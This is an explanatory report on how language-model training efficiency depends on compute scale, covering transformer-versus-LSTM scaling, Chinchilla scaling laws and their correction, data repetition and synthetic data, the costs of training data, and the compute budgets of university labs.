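The tests took place at about 10^15 FLOP, a few seconds' work for one H100. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million to see how each design improved with compute. They fitted this formula to the best results at each budget:

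loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for a modern one.

Improvements to the transformer since 2017 reduced the compute needed by a nearly constant factor at every scale tested, but the savings from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grew with scale. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4.

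A simplified example shows how a difference in slope can mislead a laboratory. Call the part of the loss above the minimum the excess loss. Suppose that an old and a new method both have an excess loss of 1 at 10^20 FLOP, that the old method's falls as C^(−0.06) and that the new method's falls as C^(−0.09). To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

(C / 10^20)^(0.09/0.06 − 1) = (C / 10^20)^0.5.

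The costs in the table are based on the assumption that a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Compute | Cost of one run | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method | Gain from new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | $2 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 0.1 |
| 10^20 FLOP | $190 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | $19,000 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.9 million | 0.58 | 0.44 | 100 |
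| 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1,000 |

In a single $2 test, the new method looks ten times worse than the old one. A laboratory could still discover its promise cheaply by running small tests of several sizes and noticing that the disadvantage shrinks as the tests get larger, but it would have to measure the scaling exponents very accurately. If its largest test used 10^18 FLOP and it estimated the new exponent as 0.085 or 0.095 instead of 0.09, it would predict a gain at 10^24 FLOP of about 30 or 300 times instead of 100.

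The transformer was easier to recognise as an improvement than the method in this example. The constants published by Gundlach and colleagues imply that it overtakes the LSTM at roughly 10^13 FLOP, far less compute than it takes to train any useful language model. Its advantage grew with compute, but even a small experiment could have revealed it.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical large budget in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. Correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all the other changes together multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360, a factor of 6.5 short of the 22,000. Measured in logarithms, the switch and the correction account for 88% of this total.

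### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The total is very sensitive to the scaling exponents. If the true difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and says the project was short of compute. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap with transformers. Commentaries on an earlier version of the paper quote a total above 20,000, which would have explained nearly the whole gain.

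The paper probably misclassified mixture of experts by counting it as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites one study that found a gain of about 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another that found about 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. Within each study, the gain increases with compute.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides advances into "compute-dependent" ones, which mainly help large models, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale. It reports tests of both kinds in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The compute-dependent advances tested included sparse attention, which makes each token look at only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored values. The compute-independent ones included layer normalisation,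 which rescales the numbers inside the model to steady its training, and FlashAttention, which speeds up the attention calculation without changing its result.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
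| Rotary encoding | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the results as support for their classification. The two compute-dependent methods did improve with model size, but the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank, and their combined gain fell by almost half. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped long before training was complete. The reported losses and gains also conflict. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

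### How much compute the inventors used

A method that helps large models most can still take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he read the original paper and estimated the total compute its researchers had used to train their models. Where possible, he also recorded the speed of their hardware.

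The table prices some of his estimates at the same $2 an hour and 30% of peak speed as before.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original experiments | Cost at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | $33 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | $74 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP | $180 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | $1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $190,000 |
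| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $290,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | $710,000 |

The transformer, by far the largest source of gains in the extrapolation to 2023, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. By his figures, 18 of them used less than 10^21 FLOP, about $1,900 worth of compute.

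Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could check them without fully training a model. But five of the nine used hardware with more capacity than eight H100s, because they were methods for spreading work over many chips. A laboratory with caps on both operations and hardware would therefore lose more of the improvements than a laboratory with only one of those caps.

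The estimates count only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts, earlier research and later tests at larger scale. If the inventors had really used ten times the estimated compute, 14 of the 36 improvements would have fallen under the 10^21 cap instead of 18. Researchers under a cap would also try to use less compute, which would raise the number of improvements that fit under it. The bigger omission may be methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret, since those companies can run the largest experiments.

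Compute per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would cost $1.9 million at the table's prices. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, so this trend does not prove that ideas now require more compute to find.

### Small experiments that carry over

Several methods that took little compute to discover also work in models far larger than the ones their inventors trained. DeepSeek's V3 uses AdamW and rotary encoding, and its pre-training took about 34,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the original rotary-encoding paper. This is good evidence that small experiments can lead to methods that large laboratories use. It is weaker evidence about how often they do, because Barnett began with methods that developers had adopted, so his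 catalogue would omit ideas that worked in small models and failed in large ones.

Improvements at small scale can also save a lot of money. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, discusses nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The post roughly attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), tuning for particular chips (2.5) and better data (8). On that breakdown, the improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 100.

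Speed records for small models also mix these sources of progress. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one 9% improvement came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library used for training. The update saves money, but not for a laboratory that has already installed it.

Researchers also use small models to choose settings for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, using 5% of the normal training data for each trial, and fitted a curve that gave the best rate for any size. Eight such trials cost 40% as much as a full run, which is $76 for a $190 run and $76 million for a $190 million run, so a reliable curve can save a large laboratory a great deal of money.

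Rules drawn from small models can also fail at larger scale. Until the Chinchilla paper corrected it, developers followed mistaken advice on model size and data that rested partly on experiments too small to show the error. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Better data may be one of the improvements that need large experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Used together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

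Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can absorb more of it, and strict filtering may force a lab to train on the same documents many times. According to research cited by Forethought, it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. Some design changes save little compute in a small model but keep a large run from becoming unstable, so a small test can understate their value.

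### Discovery, verification and benefit

The claim that algorithmic research needs compute can mean three things, and the evidence differs for each: researchers need large runs to find an idea, they need large runs to confirm it, or the idea helps only in large runs.

The evidence is weakest for discovery. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from published experiments that would now cost less than $1,900 each. But more compute can make a good idea easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. In the two-slope example, a researcher with $2 has to see promise in a method that looks ten times worse, while one with $1.9 million could lose nine tenths of the method's advantage to poor settings and still measure a tenfold gain.

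Verification takes more compute, because a laboratory has to know that an idea works in the model it plans to build. Testing 50 ideas at 10^24 FLOP would cost more than $90 million. Testing all 50 at 10^22 FLOP and only the best five at 10^24 would reduce the cost to about $10 million, but the laboratory may discard a method whose advantage appears only above 10^22 FLOP.

The evidence that the benefit depends on scale is strong for the transformer, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is less direct for reinforcement learning, which can reward a model only for attempts that succeed. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 81%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 1.6%, and the model rarely has anything to learn from. Even if someone had already thought of reasoning training, using it on a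 model like GPT-2 might have been a waste of money.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large models. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is algorithmic quality. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. At that point, even a laboratory with excellent researchers could not improve its models until it bought more compute.

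The historical estimates are less extreme. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. However, almost all of the gain at fixed compute comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so it gives little reason to expect steady doubling if compute stopped growing. Progress would also depend on the level at which compute stopped. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new methods worth using, so researchers working after an increase to 10^32 FLOP might find many that were out of reach at 10^27.

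## Trading compute for data: the Chinchilla result and what followed

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Until 2022, most developers chose larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. This was in line with a 2020 paper in which Kaplan and colleagues advised a laboratory with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

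### The Chinchilla experiments

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Models that were too small or too large for the budget both did worse, so the best size was easy to see. They also fitted a formula to all the results:

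L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the collection of text, the second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Compute links N and D through the rule used earlier for DeepSeek's models:

C ≈ 6ND

All three analyses led to nearly the same advice, to increase N and D in roughly equal proportions. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which developers lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, so their short runs performed worse than they could have. Many of their models were also very small.

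DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since DeepMind also changed how the parameters were adjusted and how text was split into tokens, and it trained only this one pair at full size.

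The published formula contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20 and its other two analyses supported 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still. The corrected version is

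L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which brings the formula back to about 20 tokens per parameter. The constants remain uncertain. The standard error of B, for example, is 1,293.

### One budget, with enough text and without

Take a budget of C = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Gopher's, which would cost about $1.1 million at the earlier $2 an hour and 30% of peak speed. The rule C ≈ 6ND then requires N × D = 10^23. At the best division, a model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as 1% more text does, so

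αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Solving the two equations with the corrected constants gives N ≈ 74 billion and D ≈ 1.36 trillion, or 18 tokens per parameter. The penalty for model size is 0.080 and the penalty for limited text is 0.076, so the loss is 1.973.

If the laboratory has less text and trains on it only once, it can spend the rest of the budget on a larger model.

| Text available | Model size at this budget | Loss | What it would take to reach 1.973 |
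|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 trillion tokens | 74 billion | 1.973 | this budget |
| 600 billion | 167 billion | 1.980 | 234 billion parameters, 1.4 times the compute |
| 300 billion | 333 billion | 1.997 | 2.3 trillion parameters, 7 times the compute |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 2.047 | impossible in one pass |

A little extra compute can make up for a small shortage of text, but the compute needed rises rapidly as the shortage grows. Below about 190 billion tokens, the penalty for limited text alone exceeds the balanced run's entire reducible loss, so no model is large enough to compensate. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With plenty of text, a laboratory could reach a loss of 1.997 with less than half of this compute budget and 2.047 with about a ninth of it. The larger models in the table are far outside the range that DeepMind tested, so the multiples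 are rough.

### Why developers use far more text than the rule advises

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. The ratio does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes.

By the corrected formula, a model with 37 billion parameters can match the 74-billion-parameter one if it trains on 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.36 trillion. Training then takes 26% more compute, but every later use takes half as much. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 10,000 for each of 200 million users. A company that expects more use than that can save compute by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule prescribes.

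Developers have for years trained models on far more than the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives figures of about 290 for Meta's Llama 2 7B and about 860 for Google's Gemma 7B. DeepSeek's V4-Flash trained on about 110 tokens for each of its parameters, or 2,500 for each parameter it uses to process a token. The rule was written for dense models, so it is unclear which of these two ratios to compare with 20. Some models stay closer to the rule, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which Epoch AI lists at 26 tokens per parameter.

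Overtraining is also worthwhile when users ask a model for many attempts at a problem and keep the best, because a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that small models kept improving when trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that the usual way of fitting the formula overestimates the benefit of so much text.

A model that is cheaper to use therefore needs more training data. A laboratory that cannot get the extra text has to train a larger model to reach the same quality, and then spends more each time a customer uses it. In the table, a laboratory limited to 600 billion tokens can match the quality of the balanced run, but its model costs three times as much to use.

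### Reading the same text again

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows about fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times as much compute calls for about twice as much text. The simplest way to make up the difference is to train on the same text several times.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and asked how much fresh text would have given the same loss. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell with each further pass, and reached half that of fresh text after about

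2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes,

where D includes the repeats. That is four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

This suggests that the laboratory with 300 billion tokens would do better to train the 74-billion-parameter model on them 4.5 times, which is within the 5.4 passes that the rule allows at 18 tokens per parameter. If the repeats are worth at least half as much as fresh text, the model has the equivalent of at least 830 billion tokens, and its loss falls from 1.997 to 1.988 or lower. This would undo at least a third of the damage at no extra cost, provided that a rule derived from such small models holds at 200 times their size.

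Too many passes over the same text cause overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. With 500 million tokens of unique text, Chai and Xiong's fitted curve reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Such a run costs about $5, and spending more makes the model worse within the range they tested.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about larger models in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a constant, R the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the amount of unique text. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the original formula recommends 700 million parameters and ten passes, while their fullest version recommends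 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, and the larger one had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. In their experiments, compute well beyond Chai and Xiong's stopping point was still useful when it was used to train a larger model.

Differences in training settings may explain some of the disagreement. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises Lovelace and colleagues, among others, for keeping settings fixed as models grow, which leads to poor recommendations. The most important of these settings is weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut Lovelace and colleagues' overfitting penalty by about 70%.

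*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a model can train on a small collection of specialised text many more times if general text is mixed in.

### Unlimited compute and a fixed supply of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With the standard recipe, adding passes over the data or parameters lowered the loss at first and then raised it. After they tuned the weight decay, in some cases to more than 30 times the usual strength, larger models lowered the loss again. Their best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

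An ensemble did better. It averages the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starting points. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

The price of this gain depends on scale. By the paper's rule of thumb, each of the five models makes 16 passes, so the ensemble takes

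5 × 6 × 1.4 billion × 16 × 200 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about $250. For that, the laboratory gets the equivalent of another 550 million tokens. But a larger collection of text calls for larger models as well as longer runs, so compute grows with the square of the text. Starting from a trillion tokens, which is 5,000 times as many, the same recipe would take 25 million times as much compute. It would cost $6.2 billion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's entire research compute in 2024, and would gain the equivalent of 2.75 trillion tokens if it worked equally well. For models trained from scratch, Kim and colleagues tested nothing above 1.6 billion tokens.

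Running five models for every answer would also take a lot of compute, but a laboratory can distil them into one. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size, and the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The researchers also tried the approach on an existing Meta model that needed more training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. The paper counts this as a 17.5-fold saving of data. That figure is generous because the model trained on more data used older settings. Better settings alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

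### Text written by models

A laboratory can also use compute to generate synthetic data, as OpenAI did with part of its research compute in 2024. One common method is to have a model rewrite web pages in the style of an encyclopaedia or as questions and answers.

In the largest test so far, a team led from Meta trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*). At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and newly generated "textbooks" alone were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so ordinary cleaning might have produced some of the same gain.

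Generating the synthetic text took little compute. The generator had about 7 billion parameters, and generators above roughly 8 billion did not reliably produce better training text. At two operations per parameter, generating a token takes 1.4 × 10^10 operations. Training the 74-billion-parameter model on that token takes 30 times as many. Generation therefore adds little to the compute needed to train a large model, but the benefit may also be small, since Kang and colleagues found synthetic text less helpful as models grew.

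Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of training on rewritten versions of a fixed collection of text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They again started with 200 million tokens, and had a Meta model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 32 times. By 32 rewrites the gain had levelled off, and the standard recipe would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to match it. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens and gave the same benefit as 96 million additional real tokens, or about 39 synthetic tokens for each real one.

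In a more effective method, the generator wrote short explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, and the researchers inserted them into the original. This raised the gain to 1.80, using about 14 generated tokens for each real token replaced, and the gain showed less sign of levelling off.

Meta had trained the generator on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge in that data. The researchers doubt that this explains all of it. Their earlier paper supports this view, because a 300-million-parameter model improved when it was trained on real text mixed with the output of a model of the same size trained only on that text.

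### Attempts in place of examples

In reinforcement learning, compute produces most of the training data, because the model learns from its own attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied how far this goes, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. The success rate r followed an S-shaped curve:

r = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

The rate starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling, r_max. C_mid is the compute at which the rate has made half its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and k is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid. Quadrupling compute from there raises the rate to 52%, and quadrupling it again raises the rate only to 57.6%.

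The curve was predictable enough that the early part of a 100,000-hour run gave a good forecast of the end, so a laboratory can predict where performance will level off and stop training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), longer attempts and larger batches raise that ceiling but slow the early gains, while a larger mixture-of-experts model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake a model with 8 billion parameters.

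Good tasks remain scarce. Because DeepSeek's GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, a model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all succeed or all fail. As the model improves, its developer needs harder tasks, and somebody has to design them and make sure the model cannot cheat the scoring.

### What developers pay for data

Most pre-training text has cost developers almost nothing, because they copy it from the public web. They pay for some of the rest. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year to use its articles, including for training. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. That payment is a poor guide to the price of a licence, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

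Specialist work costs more per word than articles do. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade examples, said in October 2025 that it paid them over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of their time costs as much as 42 hours on a chip.

Agents need practice environments, such as a copy of an online shop or an office program. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Anthropic has not published what it spent, but its accounts show that at most $3.8 billion of its research expense in the first half of 2026 went on everything other than compute, including pay. At $1 billion a year, six months of spending on environments would have been 13% of that $3.8 billion, and about 8% of what Anthropic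 spent on research compute.

These sums would look small if developers had to pay for all the text they use. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 models. They assumed 30 words a minute, a typing speed that allows no time for thinking, and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training for every model, and 300 times as much for GPT-4.

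For DeepSeek's V3, they put the ratio of data cost to training cost at 6,000. The result depends on the number of words assumed per token. At three quarters of a word per token, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would cost $24 billion, about 4,000 times its $5.6 million training cost. The ratio is also higher because it counts only the final training run, and a developer's total research compute can be ten times larger. On the other hand, the assumed wage is very low for skilled writing. The same method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $86,000, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

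Kandpal and Raffel suggest that researchers work out the cheapest combination of text and compute, whereas Chinchilla's rule considers only compute. At the wage they assume, a new token would cost about $0.0016, some 2,000 times as much as training the 74-billion-parameter model on it once. At that price, a laboratory would train repeatedly on its existing text, use larger models and train ensembles long before it paid people to write more. At very large scale, new text could become the cheaper option. Replacing 2.75 trillion tokens with the ensemble would cost $6.2 billion, while writing them would cost $4.4 billion.

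The paper also sets out objections to paying for text on this basis. A programmer who learns from a blog post owes its author nothing, and a model arguably also turns its training text into something new. Replacement cost is a doubtful measure of what developers should pay, because people wrote most of the text for other reasons and many developers can train on the same copy. Compulsory payment could also shut out smaller laboratories. Of ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would owe more than a tenth of their annual revenue for the text used to train a single model, including three that would owe more than their full annual revenue.

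## University labs: which projects a small compute budget allows

A university research group usually has to fit its experiments to a few shared GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about what they could use for one experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for several days. Some could keep four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four consumer cards. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its figures are a rough guide.

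Few academics can get around these limits by renting chips, since 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Renting also costs more than buying over five years. A machine with eight A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for that period. For 41% of respondents, the university's cluster could not spread a job over several machines, which limits a run to the chips in one machine, often eight or fewer.

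### Paying more or waiting longer

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long university lab hardware would take to reproduce published models. They timed a few training steps and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original run. Pythia-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s with default settings, the run would take 41 days. Faster code and better use of memory cut this to 18 days without changing the training recipe.

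The table uses their 2024 prices and measured times. It spreads the cost of each machine over five years of constant use and leaves out electricity and repairs. The last column is for a study that compares four model designs by training each from three random starting points, for a total of 12 runs.

| Machine | Price | One run | Hardware cost per run | Twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s (consumer cards) | $4,000 | 109 days | $240 | 3.6 years |
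| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 days | $350 | 1 year |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 days | $840 | 7 months |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 days | $530 | 6 months |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 days | $570 | 3 months |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 days | $550 | 7 weeks |

The slowest machine is the cheapest per run, so a group that wants to reproduce one model and can wait has little reason to buy a faster one. But comparing four designs on that machine would take most of a PhD, so a student would probably choose another research question.

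Whether a faster machine is worth its price depends on what the student does while waiting. Suppose a student costs a grant $50,000 a year, or $137 a day. Four H100s cost $109,000 more than eight RTX 3090s and finish the 12 runs 264 days sooner. If the student would otherwise sit idle, that time is worth $36,000, and the H100s pay for themselves after three such studies. If the student can do useful work during half the wait, that takes six studies.

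Many groups cannot directly trade a student's salary for more time on the cluster, because grants pay the students while the university supplies the chips. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes both this central funding and mixed systems in which researchers who contribute money get priority. A mixed system lets a group spend part of its grant on chip time, but it favours disciplines that attract larger grants.

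### Compute needed for different projects

Training is only one kind of AI research, and the next table compares how long several kinds would take on four H100s. The first two rows use reported or measured chip-hours. The fine-tuning row uses DeepSeek's smallest distilled model and its 32-billion-parameter one, and the data row assumes ten runs at the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiments. Two rows are worked examples that assume two operations per parameter per token. One is an evaluation in which a 32-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 1,000 tasks. The other is from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its output, and it records the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Where no measured time exists, the table assumes the chips run at 30% of their peak speed.

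| Project | Compute | Chip-hours | Time on four H100s | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 million | 80 years | chips |
| Training Pythia-1B | at most 2 × 10^21 | 770 | 8 days | chips, if the study needs many runs |
| Fine-tuning an open model | 3.6 × 10^19 to 7.7 × 10^20 | 33 to 710 | 8 hours to 7 days | people for small models, chips for large ones |
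| Comparing collections of training text | 10^20 | 90 | 1 day | people, until the result needs a large test |
| Evaluation | 10^19 | 10 | 2 to 3 hours | people to write and check the tasks |
| Interpretability on open weights | 2 × 10^18 | 1.5 | under an hour | people |
| Theory | almost none | almost none | almost none | people |

These are examples, and a project of any type can be much larger. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the evaluation could take several times as long. An interpretability study would also need more compute if it trained extra networks to interpret the recorded activity. The limits in the last column are judgements, but they fit what academics told Khandelwal and colleagues. Between 70% and 80% of them used GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained models,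 all with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. Only about 13% of the papers were on pre-training, and these reported significantly more GPUs than papers on post-training or on running finished models. The median paper used four GPUs, but only about one paper in six reported a GPU count. When the researchers asked authors, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their papers indicated, in some cases for experiments they had left out.

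In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. If all four worked full time at $50,000 a year, they would cost $67,000. Four chips running day and night for the same period would cost $24,000 at $2 an hour. By this rough estimate, the project would spend almost $3 on people for each dollar of compute, or about $1.40 if the contributors worked half time. OpenAI spent between 14 and 30 cents on people for each dollar of compute in 2024.

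### Who trains large models

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". They analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and the 50 top-ranked universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off.

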